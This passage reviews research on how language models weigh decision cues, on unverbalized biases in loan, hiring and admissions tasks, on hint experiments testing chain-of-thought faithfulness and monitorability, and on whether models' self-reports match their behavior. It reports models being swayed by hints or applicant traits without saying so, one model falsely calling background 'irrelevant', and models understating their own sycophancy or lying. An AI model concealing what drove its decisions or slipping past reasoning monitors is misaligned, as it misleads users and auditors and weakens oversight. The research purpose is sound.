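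*Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), a meta-analysis by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, examined the terms of this equation in 249 task environments from about five decades of research. In a slightly larger working version, they found that achievement was fairly high on average and similar in predictable and unpredictable environments. Achievement was also similar in laboratory and field studies, but its components differed. Doherty and colleagues add that G is typically high in people, and that the second half of the equation is usually small enough to ignore.

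#### When the decisive cue is not on the list

The second half of the equation matters more when researchers have missed a cue. Suppose a critic uses the shortcut that Saunders and colleagues suggested and recognizes careless writers by their style, but style is not on the list. If style is unrelated to the listed cues, R_s will be low and the critic will look inconsistent. If careless writers do make more mistakes, C will also be positive, because style helps the critic judge some summaries correctly and the formula omits it. Researchers can check for real inconsistency by repeating some cases. If the critic gives the same verdict each time but the formula predicts its verdicts poorly, the critic is probably using an unlisted cue or combining the listed ones in a way that a linear formula can't express.

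A missing cue is harder to notice when it correlates with a listed one. Suppose the critic judges only by length, which has a correlation of 0.6 with the number of names. If the list includes names but not length, the regression gives names 0.6 times the weight length would get, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the critic counts names. If they add length, the weight of names falls to zero. The stronger the correlation, the better the wrong formula predicts the verdicts, so a good fit doesn't show that the list is complete. With an open-weight model, researchers can also look for the cue in its internal states, as Laubrock did for judgments of authorship.

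### How models weigh cues

Two studies from 2026 applied cue analysis to language models. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) compared models with institutions whose past decisions were on record. They took 1,000 European Court of Human Rights decisions on whether someone had received a fair trial, and described each case by 45 yes-or-no cues, such as whether there were problems with delay or access to a lawyer. They had ten models decide the same cases, then fitted one formula to the court's decisions and one to each model's. Each formula gives every cue a weight. They compared these weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two sets of weights have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

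The similarity between the models' weights and the court's ranged from −0.21 for GPT-5.4-nano to 0.84 for GPT-5.4-mini. GPT-5.4-mini had also coded the cues from the case texts, which might have given it an advantage, but Grok 4.1 Fast scored just as high without doing so. Models whose weights were closer to the court's also agreed with its rulings more often.

The models did much worse on 600 credit decisions from an old German dataset, half of them favorable. A formula fitted to the historical decisions was right 71.5 percent of the time, compared with 44 to 54 percent for the five models tested. The models' decisions were far from random, since formulas fitted to those decisions predicted them with an AUC above 0.9. But the weights in these formulas had close to zero or negative similarity to the weights in the historical formula. The models therefore applied a consistent policy that differed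 from the lender's, which corresponds to a high R_s and a low G in the lens model equation.

Accuracy alone would not have shown how much these policies differed. DeepSeek-v3.2 rated 5.5 percent of applicants as good risks and GPT-5.4-mini rated 68 percent, yet they were right about equally often. The historical decisions are also a questionable standard, because they gave weight to applicants' sex, marital status and foreign-worker status. When Weller and Barkett told the models how the lender had weighted the cues, the models gave more weight to financial cues such as the applicant's checking account, but not to these personal ones. The models may have been resisting discriminatory instructions, although they also failed to adopt much of the lender's policy in general.

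Weller and Barkett estimated weights from existing cases. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, instead wrote 500 scenarios in which they could change one cue and keep the rest the same. In one test, two sources disagreed about a fact, such as where an object was. Trusted checks had confirmed seven of one source's last eight reports and four of the other's. The researchers swapped these track records and measured how much more often the model sided with a source when it had the better record. In a separate context, they asked the model which source had the better record.

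| Model | Identified the better record | Effect of swapping the records | Effect of the order of events | Effect of the order in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 44.2 | −8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 68.2 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 25.3 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 58.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 99.8 | −0.2 |

The effects are in percentage points, on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. All five models could tell which source was more reliable, but Qwen3.8-27B ignored reliability when choosing, while GPT-6 Sol always followed the more reliable source. A model like Qwen3.8-27B could easily make the Plymouth doctors' mistake and name the track record as a reason for its choice, because it knows that track records matter. Zhang and colleagues did not ask the models for their reasons, so the study doesn't show whether they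 make this mistake.

The captured weight of a cue also depends on the task and prompt. Whether reports came from independent observations or from the same one had an effect of only 0.7 points on GPT-6 Sol in a design that crossed three cues, but 42.3 points in a simpler comparison of two reports. Repeating the relevant facts just before the decision raised the effect of the track record on Qwen3.5-27B from 1.0 to 25.6 points. Organizing the facts by source and adding a rule for weighing evidence raised it to 64.4 points.

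### Testing a cue by editing the input

A regression on existing cases can't rule out that an omitted cue explains the result. An edited-input test is more direct because researchers make two versions of the same case that differ in only one cue and give each to the model in a separate context. If the decision changes more often in one direction than in the other, the edit caused the difference. This works only if the edit changes nothing else that matters, and researchers still have to think of the cue to test.

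In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for cues that drive a model's decisions. They tested seven models on three decisions: whether to interview applicants for a software job (1,336 résumés), approve loans (2,500 applications) and admit students to university (1,500 applications). They call a cue an unverbalized bias if it systematically shifts a model's decisions but the model rarely cites it as a reason. They use "bias" to mean any such shift, fair or unfair.

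To find candidate cues, a program sorted the cases for each task into ten groups of similar cases and took three from each. Another AI model read these 30 cases, without seeing the tested model's answers, and suggested cues that might affect a decision. For each cue, it also wrote instructions for adding the cue to a case, removing it, and recognizing it in a written explanation. An AI judge then rejected the 42 percent of candidate cues whose edits also changed something else.

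The researchers next dropped any cue that the tested model cited in more than 30 percent of its answers to the unedited cases. They tested the remaining cues on about 200 cases at first and doubled the number at each stage. To save computation, they stopped testing a cue early when the evidence for it was very strong or when it had almost no chance of becoming significant. At each stage, they also dropped a cue if the model cited it in more than 30 percent of the pairs in which the decision had flipped. Merely repeating the cue from the application did not count as citing it.

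In one pair, two loan applications from a man named Miguel Garcia differed only in a sentence about his religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other. It discussed the same ratio of debt to income in both answers, calling it an insurmountable concern in one and saying that his creditworthiness outweighed it in the other. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4 percent of the flipped cases. (The applicant in this pair had a Hispanic name and a Hindu affiliation, an unlikely combination of the kind that independent cues can produce.)

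The detected effects ranged from about 1.5 to 6 percentage points:

| Model and task | Applicants the model favored | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Ethnic minorities | 6.0 points |
| QwQ-32B, admissions | Women | 6.0 points |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Applicants with better English | 4.8 points |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Spanish speakers | 4.0 points |
| GPT-4.1, loans | Women | 1.5 points |

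Every gender effect favored women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favored minorities. The automated search found gender and race effects that earlier researchers had found on the same résumés by testing for them deliberately, which is reassuring. The preferences for Spanish, good English and formal writing were new findings. All seven models are about a year old or older, so current models may not have the same biases.

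Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the method on biases they had planted. They instructed Gemma 3 27B to favor or disfavor a cue, and either to hide the bias or to state it openly. The method detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones. It missed the other six because the AI judge mistook ordinary financial reasoning for a mention of the cue.

#### A worked example

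Suppose researchers test one cue on 2,000 loan applications, each written with and without the cue. The model makes the same decision on both versions in 1,860 pairs. It approves only the version with the cue in 90 pairs, and only the version without it in 50. The cue therefore raises the approval rate by (90 − 50) / 2,000, or 2 percentage points.

McNemar's test ignores the unchanged pairs and asks whether the 140 flips divide more unevenly than a series of coin tosses would. The test statistic is

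(90 − 50)² / (90 + 50) = 1,600 / 140 ≈ 11.4

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0007. Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If researchers had compared two separate groups of 2,000 applicants with approval rates of 51 and 49 percent, the p-value would have been about 0.2.

Testing many cues will produce some significant results by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of cues tested. This cue passes if 50 cues are tested, which sets the threshold at 0.001, but fails if 100 are tested, which lowers it to 0.0005. The method therefore misses some real but small effects.

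The verbalization rate is the share of cases in which the model's stated reasoning mentions a cue known to have changed the decision. If the model mentions the cue in 14 of the 140 flipped pairs, the rate is 10 percent. This is below the 30 percent limit, so the cue counts as an unverbalized bias.

But the cue may not have caused all 140 flips. A model's decision on a borderline application can change because of random sampling or an irrelevant change in wording, and such flips should go in both directions about equally often. If all 50 flips against the cue were random, about 50 of the other 90 probably were too. The cue then caused only about 40 flips, and the model had no reason to cite it in the other 100 or so. If all 14 citations came from those 40 flips, the verbalization rate is 35 percent and the cue no longer counts as an unverbalized bias. Some of the 50 flips may instead be real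 effects in the opposite direction, which would make this correction too large. Collecting several decisions for each version would help distinguish random flips from real effects, but Arcuschin and colleagues collected only one.

#### What counts as citing a cue

The 30 percent limit is a practical choice. It excludes a cue that a model cites in 35 percent of flipped cases, even though the model omits that cue from most of its explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues found that most cues had either very high or very low citation rates, so moving the limit made little difference.

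A bigger problem is that the method counts denials as mentions, so describing religion as "not a factor" counts as citing it. Grok 4.1 Fast often brought up applicants' backgrounds, and in loan decisions it called them "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background did change the decision, that statement is false, but the method would still treat the cue as verbalized. Finding no unverbalized biases in Grok's admissions decisions is therefore weak evidence that it explains them honestly or that it has no biases.

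AI judges also decide whether an explanation cites a cue. The judge that Arcuschin and colleagues used agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 samples, and it tended to mark cues as cited when the annotators did not. This tendency makes the reported biases more credible but causes the method to miss others.

### Planting a hint

In a hint experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint that should have no bearing on the answer. The hint points to a wrong option, for example by stating that a Stanford professor favors C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the change, and the model's chain of thought should include it as a reason.

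Chance can still inflate the count of switches to the hinted answer. If there are four options, a model that switches answers at random will pick the hinted one a third of the time. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this problem by using open-ended questions that the model answers correctly without the hint. The verbalization rate is the share of switches to the hinted answer in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence.

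The best-known results come from *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (Yanda Chen and colleagues, 2025), which used six types of hints. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that when a hint changed a model's answer in these tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so a lack of space doesn't explain the omissions.

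Young ran similar tests on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of the 10,276 cases in which it had changed their answer. The rates ranged from 39.7 percent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not clearly better. For one measure of these rates, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For a second, a program searched for keywords, and three AI judges voted on the cases in which it found none.

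| The hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords and three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favors this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A tag next to the question contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

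The two methods' results differ most for the professor hint, probably because the keyword search counts any mention of a professor. A model can mention the professor's opinion, claim to have worked out the answer independently, and still have switched because of the professor. The wording of the hints also matters. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8 percent of Young's hints, almost twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, but the judge may also have been more lenient, and the model may have changed. We can therefore learn little about a model by comparing its verbalization rate with others unless the hints and the judging were the same.

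A user who sees only the final answer is much less likely to learn that the model mentioned the hint. In a rougher count based on keywords alone, the models mentioned it in about 87.5 percent of their reasoning texts but only 28.6 percent of their answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93 percent of its reasoning texts and 0 percent of its answers.

#### Hints that require calculation

In *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026) tested 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 science questions that it could usually answer correctly. Their simple hint was a wrong answer placed in a tag next to the question. They measured how often a model gave that answer without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often it gave the same answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b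 and Nemotron3-120b to 38 points for GPT-5.5.

How often a model follows hints does not predict how often it fails to mention them. Gemini 3 Flash followed simple hints most often but omitted them at an average rate, while GPT-5.5 omitted them most often but followed only a moderate number. Researchers should report both rates. A model that is rarely influenced by hints and never mentions them may pose less of a problem than one that is often influenced and usually mentions them, even though a monitor that reads the reasoning will catch only the second.

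The researchers also gave hints that the models had to work out, such as a sum of letter positions whose remainder after division by four identified the planted answer. For most models, unacknowledged use of these hints fell close to zero. The models may have been unable to do the calculation without writing it down, where a reader could see it, or they may have been less willing to follow a hint once they had to reason about it explicitly. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of these hints, but almost always worked them out openly.

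This is good news for people who monitor models for complicated plans, but it doesn't help much with the biases that Arcuschin and colleagues found, because a model can detect an applicant's name or religion without writing out a calculation. The standard of disclosure also differed, since for complex hints the AI judge looked for a written calculation, not for a statement that the result had influenced the answer.

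A model can mention a cue without acknowledging that it influenced the answer, even when the cue is a simple hint. Dhoot and colleagues examined OLMo-3, whose developers published versions from several stages of training. When the final version followed a hint without acknowledging its influence, its reasoning still mentioned the planted information about three-quarters of the time. It often discussed the question's supposed success rate, which was in the same block of text as the planted answer.

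### When leaving out a small influence matters

*The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* argues that it is unreasonable to expect models to list every factor behind a decision, since there may be more factors than anyone could write down. We don't expect this of people either. On this view, experiments with hints show only that models, like people, leave some factors out.

A hint that the model doesn't mention can also affect its answer by influencing the reasons it does state. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes experiments with a small reasoning model, R1-Qwen-14B, on questions where it had followed a hint without mentioning it. The researchers copied the first few sentences of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. Generally, the more sentences they copied, the more often the model reached the hinted answer. The hint had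 apparently made each step slightly more favorable to that answer. In a similar test with résumés, an applicant's ethnicity and gender changed how often a model wrote that the applicant was too senior for the job, and such statements affected its evaluation.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, distinguish an incomplete explanation from an unfaithful one. They had three small models write many explanations of each hinted answer and calculated the chance that at least one in a set would mention the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance with 16 explanations was almost 90 percent for Gemma 3 4B but below 50 percent for the other two models. More explanations made little difference for hints in tags or visual marks.

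This shows that Gemma can mention the professor, but not that its explanations are usually adequate. If a model mentions a hint in 10 percent of its explanations, there is an 81 percent chance that at least one of 16 independent explanations will mention it. But a user normally reads only one explanation, which has a 90 percent chance of omitting the hint.

How serious an omission is depends on what the explanation is for. In the loan example, the decision stayed the same in 93 percent of the pairs, and an explanation of one of these decisions could omit the cue without misleading anyone much. The flipped cases are mostly borderline, so many other small changes might have flipped them too. An explanation of a flipped decision that cites only the applicant's debts is incomplete, but the debts may well have mattered more than the cue.

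For someone who audits the lender, the same 2-point effect would add up to 20,000 approvals in a million applications. The auditor would also care what the cue is, because a slight preference for formal writing may be harmless, while a lender may have no right to consider religion at all. Small effects are also very hard to notice in individual explanations, since each one can sound reasonable. Claude Sonnet 4 gave plausible arguments both for approving Miguel Garcia's loan and for rejecting it. An auditor could ask the model how much religion counts in its decisions overall and compare the answer with the measured effect, rather than expect it to mention religion in every explanation.

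## Comparing the weights a model states with the weights it uses

Researchers have compared what models say about themselves with what the models do, and their conclusions differ widely. Some found that models report their weights almost as accurately as people report theirs, while others found that models describe themselves no better than an outsider could.

### How to ask

The simplest method is to ask for a rating. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, asked models to rate each of five attributes from −100 to 100, where a negative number means more of the attribute makes an option less attractive. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, used two other formats, asking the model either to name the attribute that mattered most to its choice or to score how decisive each attribute was from 0 to 1. Hoffman's method of dividing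 100 points among the attributes would also work. It stops a model from calling everything important, which was the Plymouth doctors' main error, but it doesn't show whether an attribute counts for or against an option.

Researchers could also mix a model's set of weights with sets from other models and ask the model which is its own, as Reilly and Doherty did with students. The model might just choose the set that looks most sensible, so the other models should see the same list. The result is evidence of self-knowledge only if the model picks its own set more often than the other models pick that set.

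The model should state its weights in a separate context from its decisions. Otherwise it could infer the weights from its decisions, as any reader could, or adjust its decisions to match the weights it stated. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, asked 11 models how they intended to respond to social pressure and then tested whether they gave in to it. Stated intentions correlated with behavior at 0.47 when both were measured in the same conversation, but at −0.07 when they were measured in separate conversations. The models answered the questions fairly consistently in both settings, but their behavior changed, and how much a model gave in after answering the questions did not predict how much it gave in without them.

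### Correlating the two sets of weights

Suppose a critic of summaries relies mainly on length. The table shows the critic's captured weights, rescaled so the largest is 100, and two reports the critic might give.

| Cue | Captured weight | First report | Second report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Names missing from the source | 40 | 90 | 90 |
| Spelling errors | 20 | 60 | 60 |
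| Vague wording | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Direct quotations | −10 | 10 | 10 |

The first report's correlation with the captured weights is −0.05 and the second's is 0.85, although the reports differ on only one cue. Because a single cue can change a correlation over five cues this much, researchers need to test many kinds of decisions. Plunkett and colleagues used 100 kinds with five attributes each, which gave them 500 pairs of weights.

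A correlation also ignores scale, so a model that doubled all its stated weights would get the same result. When weights can be negative, much of the correlation may come from getting the signs right. If the captured weights range evenly from −100 to 100, a model that reported only 50 or −50 for each attribute, always with the right sign, would reach a correlation of 0.87. It would reach 0.54 if it got the sign right for 81 percent of the attributes. Researchers should also report how often the signs agree and how well the sizes match.

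### Correcting for unreliable measurement

Both sets of weights contain random error, which lowers the correlation between them. Reliability measures how free an estimate is from such error. To estimate it for captured weights, researchers can fit one regression to half of the decisions and another to the rest, then correlate the two sets of weights. If this correlation is h, the reliability of weights fitted to all the decisions is about 2h / (1 + h), so 0.67 between halves becomes 0.80. They can do the same for stated weights by splitting the questions. The correction is

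corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of stated weights × reliability of captured weights)

If the observed correlation is 0.54 and the reliabilities are 0.85 and 0.80, the corrected value is 0.54 / √0.68, or about 0.65. This estimates what the correlation would be with unlimited decisions and questions.

The reliabilities in this example are assumptions, and the corrected value depends on them. The 0.54 comes from Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4o, whose captured weights correlated 0.84 with the weights the researchers had tried to instill. An estimate's correlation with any other variable can't exceed the square root of the estimate's reliability, so the reliability of the captured weights must have been at least 0.84², or about 0.71. With that minimum, the corrected value would be about 0.70.

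The correction increases the uncertainty as well as the estimate. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) found a correlation of 0.40 between how verbose models said they were and how verbose people judged them to be. Because the human ratings had a reliability of only 0.31, the correction raised the correlation to 0.71. But the 95 percent interval around the original figure was −0.18 to 0.70, and multiplying its ends by the same factor gives about −0.3 to 1.2, even though a correlation cannot exceed 1.

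The correction is useless when reliability is very low. In the human ratings of AI answers that Chen and colleagues analyzed, the correlation between halves was only 0.02 for a person's captured weights, but 0.55 to 0.76 for their stated reasons. Even a person with perfect insight would show a correlation of only about 0.2, and the correction would multiply any result, including noise, by more than five.

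A reliable report can still be inaccurate, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time is perfectly reliable. In Freedman and Toni's study, the 0 to 1 scores identified the same attribute more consistently than direct answers did across varied prompts and repeated samples, but they were no more accurate.

### Preferences instilled by training

Plunkett and colleagues gave models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 agents, each with one kind of decision. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height for condos. The researchers drew a random weight between −100 and 100 for each attribute, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. An agent always preferred the option with the higher weighted sum.

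The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each agent, 5,000 in all. The training data never included the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices for each agent, and a logistic regression on these choices gave the model's captured weights. The captured weights correlated 0.84 and 0.87 with the agents' random weights, so both models had largely learned the preferences. In separate contexts, the researchers showed the models ten more pairs of options per agent. They asked the models to report only how heavily they had weighted each attribute, not which option they chose, and averaged the ten answers.

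| Correlation between stated and captured weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled preferences, reports by the original model | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Instilled preferences, reports by the fine-tuned model | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Native preferences, before training on accurate reports | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Native preferences, after training on accurate reports | 0.71 | 0.70 |

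The first row is a control. The original models had the same common sense as the fine-tuned ones but had not learned the agents' preferences, and their reports were almost unrelated to the captured weights. They served as the counterpart to Nisbett and Wilson's observers, and here the fine-tuned models' self-reports were far more accurate than the original models' guesses.

For the third row, the researchers gave the fine-tuned models examples of correct reports for 50 agents and tested them on the other 50, then swapped the groups. For the last two rows, they used 100 new agents whose preferences the models had never learned. To decide which of two cereals Jean Valjean would prefer, for example, a model had to rely on its own idea of what he would like. Training on reports about the original agents also improved the models' reports about the new ones. The best result for people that Plunkett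 and colleagues know of is about 0.80.

Some of this improvement may come from learning to use the scale. A model might at first think the question is about importance and give noise a high positive rating, even though its choices favor quiet refrigerators. About half the weights in the training reports were negative, which would have taught the model to use negative numbers for attributes that count against an option. The experiment doesn't separate learning the scale from better knowledge of the weights.

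The results for native preferences are also weaker evidence of self-knowledge than those for instilled ones, because common sense could have shaped both the choices and the reports. A second model asked to guess the first one's weights might have done equally well. Even for instilled preferences, Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models examined their own processes. Fine-tuning on the choices might have given them a tendency to make the right reports as a side effect. (Researchers dispute what should count as introspection, as the next section explains.)

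### Accurate decisions before accurate reports

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment with open-weight models, which let them follow the reports during training and look inside the models. They trained adapters, small sets of extra parameters added to a frozen model, on the choices of 100 characters. They estimated the weights a model used for a character from the probabilities it gave the options in 16 decisions. They averaged 24 reports to get the stated weights.

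Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters all learned to choose well, and their captured weights eventually correlated about 0.9 with the intended ones. The models were much less accurate at reporting their weights. Before training, every model except the smallest had reported its weights better than chance, probably because common sense guided both its choices and its reports. After training on random preferences, only the 32-billion-parameter model began to return to its earlier reporting accuracy.

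The researchers then tuned the training of this largest model and compared an early checkpoint (a saved version of the model) with a later one. At the early checkpoint, the model's captured weights correlated 0.82 with the intended weights, but its stated weights correlated only about 0.25 with the captured ones. At the later checkpoint, these figures were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had become much better at reporting its preferences while training only on decisions. A model can therefore make good decisions before it can describe its preferences accurately, and it may learn to describe them with further training.

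The delay did not occur in every case. Depending on the training settings, Gemma 4 31B's reports either grew more accurate at the same time as its decisions or stayed poor. When the Qwen model could reason before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training, though the researchers tested only one training run this way.

The 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models ended up with negative correlations, so they tended to report wanting more of what their choices avoided. Atkinson and colleagues have no firm explanation for this. Because the preferences were random, a consistently reversed report must contain information about them. An auditor could correct for the reversal, but only after comparing the reports with the model's decisions.

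#### Shared mechanisms

Atkinson and colleagues distinguish a faithful report, which matches the model's behavior, from a grounded one, which is also caused by the process it describes. A model could give a faithful report by guessing correctly or through a separate mechanism, so they tested whether models that report faithfully use the same internal components to decide and to report.

They first removed adapter layers one after another and found that the later checkpoint depended on layers five or six places closer to the input than the early checkpoint did. They suggest that a model can report its preferences once it stores them in early enough layers for its existing language abilities to use. A test with the 14-billion-parameter model supports this. The model reported poorly when the adapter covered all 40 layers, but much better when it covered only the first 10, 15 or 20. Adapters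 on only the later layers did not produce accurate reports.

Next, the researchers trained 32 pairs of small adapters, each pair on one new character, with one adapter on top of the early checkpoint and the other on top of the later one. They estimated how much each part of an adapter contributed to decisions and to reports, and compared the two patterns by cosine similarity. The average similarity was 0.34 for the faithful models and 0.08 for the unfaithful ones. The researchers also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. The faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover a given share of the adapter's effect.

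This method doesn't require anyone to read the reports, so it might eventually help with claims that nobody can check against behavior. But the scores of the two groups overlap, so it can't yet classify an individual model. All the faithful models were also built on the later checkpoint, so some of the difference between the groups may come from other changes during training. Within the early checkpoint, characters whose preferences the model reported more accurately had more similar patterns, but the correlation was only 0.20, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38.

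### Preferences that models already have

Freedman and Toni studied ordinary preferences, with no fine-tuning. Four models, each with and without reasoning, chose between two options that differed on four attributes. For a drug, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, each rated low, medium or high. A regression fitted to 400 problems predicted 80.4 percent of the models' choices on 100 new ones. But the attribute a model called most important had the most influence in the regression only 61.0 percent of the time.

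Even 61 percent may not show much self-knowledge. Neither option was ever better on every attribute, and if the levels were random, the chosen option was usually better on only one or two. A model that named one of these at random would match the regression roughly 50 to 60 percent of the time, even allowing for the choices the regression got wrong. The models did distinguish relevant attributes from irrelevant ones. When the researchers replaced durability with the symmetry of the packaging or the thickness of the label's border, the models almost never named the replacement.

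To check whether the regression or the model was right when they disagreed, Freedman and Toni took 314 such cases and removed one attribute at a time. Removing the attribute that the regression had identified changed the choice in 59.2 percent of cases, compared with 36.0 percent for the attribute that the model had named. Some disagreements were between two attributes of similar influence. Where one attribute clearly had the most influence, models named a different one in only 11 percent of cases.

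Other researchers compare the general principles a model states with its choices in specific scenarios, which economists call stated and revealed preferences. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) asked GPT-4.1 whether people prioritize looks over money when choosing a partner, and it said yes. Answering as "Peter", it then chose a very attractive woman over one with a higher income. When only the genders were switched, so that "Kate" was choosing between men, it chose the man with the higher income. It explained Kate's choice by compatibility and did not mention gender.

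Across 23 such principles, how often GPT-4.1 followed a principle in the scenarios differed from how often it endorsed that principle in general by an average of 37 percentage points, compared with 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. But some of the general questions don't ask for the model's own preference. A model can answer that most people put looks first and still choose differently for Kate. So some of the measured deviation comes from comparing answers to two different questions.

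The answers that researchers allow also affect the result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed neutral on 84 percent of the general questions, so Gu and colleagues left it out of the comparison. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested this effect with 24 models. When models could be neutral or decline to state a preference, the preferences they did state agreed much better with their forced choices in scenarios. When they could also decline to choose in the scenarios, the correlation fell to near zero or below. A correlation between stated and revealed preferences is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which answers were allowed.

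### Self-reports that describe AI in general

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether a model's account of itself describes that model in particular. They measured 12 models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) on nine evaluations of behavior such as sycophancy, discrimination and lying under pressure. Each evaluation covered many situations. For sycophancy, the situations were exam subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each subject when a user objected. They then asked for predictions of these rates and correlated the predictions with the measured rates.

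| What the predictor saw | The model about itself | The model about AI agents in general | An outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' reports about themselves) |
| The model's record in other situations | 0.19 | not tested | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4 as analyst) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' predictions about themselves) |

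A model given its own record predicted its behavior less accurately than an outside analyst given the same record. Given the exact questions, a model did no better when asked about itself than when asked about capable AI agents in general. Averaging many predictions removes noise, which gives the other models' figure of 0.35 an advantage. But without averaging, individual models' predictions fit their own behavior barely better than they fit other models' behavior (0.27 versus 0.25).

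The correlation of 0.04 is low partly because models denied the behavior. Many gave nearly the same answer for every situation, such as that they would never give in to pressure, and the researchers scored constant answers as zero. When the researchers instead asked in which of two situations the behavior was more likely, the correlation rose to 0.22. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models also estimated their own rates to be about 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

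Larger models did not clearly do better. The newest models in the study, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, had a more accurate idea of how AI assistants behave, but not of how they themselves differ from other assistants. The confidence interval is wide enough to allow a small improvement.

Contreras compared models rather than situations. He wrote 300 questionnaire items about behavior typical of AI models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers grouped into five stable traits. He then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same traits. On average, the models' self-reports correlated only 0.09 with the human ratings.

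Unreliable ratings don't explain this result. People rated caution most reliably, yet models that called themselves more cautious were, if anything, rated slightly less cautious (−0.14). Self-reports and ratings correlated most for verbosity (0.40), but self-reported verbosity barely predicted how many words a model wrote (0.12). The questionnaire may partly explain the mismatch. When Contreras asked about the same behaviors through short scenarios with a choice of actions, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on the questionnaire.

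### When the question changes the state

Some questions concern a model's current state rather than a lasting preference. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models of up to 27 billion parameters rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were during conversations. They also trained probes for these states and took probe readings before and after each question.

Probe scores taken before the question explained about 2 percent of the variation in the ratings, even where the two had a clear positive association. Scores taken after the question explained 13.6 percent. Asking the question shifted the scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply shifted them by the same amount, so the shift did not depend on the question being about emotion.

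When the researchers pushed the internal states along a probe's direction, the ratings usually moved the expected way, so the models seem to use this information. But a rating was more closely related to its own probe than to the other three in only 9 of 32 cases, and larger models did no better. The probe after the question may also partly detect the rating that the model is about to give, which would exaggerate the difference between before and after.

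These results matter less for cue weights, because researchers estimate the weights from decisions the model makes without being asked about them. Asking may still cause errors, because a model asked how heavily it weighs ceiling height might process the two condos differently from one asked to choose between them.

### Why the results differ

The studies tested different kinds of self-report. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether a model can accurately report which attributes matter more in its choices, Blandfort and Pawar tested whether it can report in which situations it behaves worse, and Contreras tested whether it can report how it compares with other models. A model could easily be right that it prefers quiet refrigerators but wrong about whether it is less cautious than Gemini, since that comparison also requires information about how Gemini behaves.

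The source of the preference also matters. Random preferences instilled by training differ completely from what common sense suggests, so a correct report must reflect what the model learned. Ordinary behavior is often much the same in all models, so little of what a model could report about itself is specific to it. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4 percent of the reliably measured variation in their test of exam ability was specific to one model. This can't be the whole explanation, because the figure was as high as 97 percent in tests of whether AI agents follow policies, and self-reports were almost useless there too.

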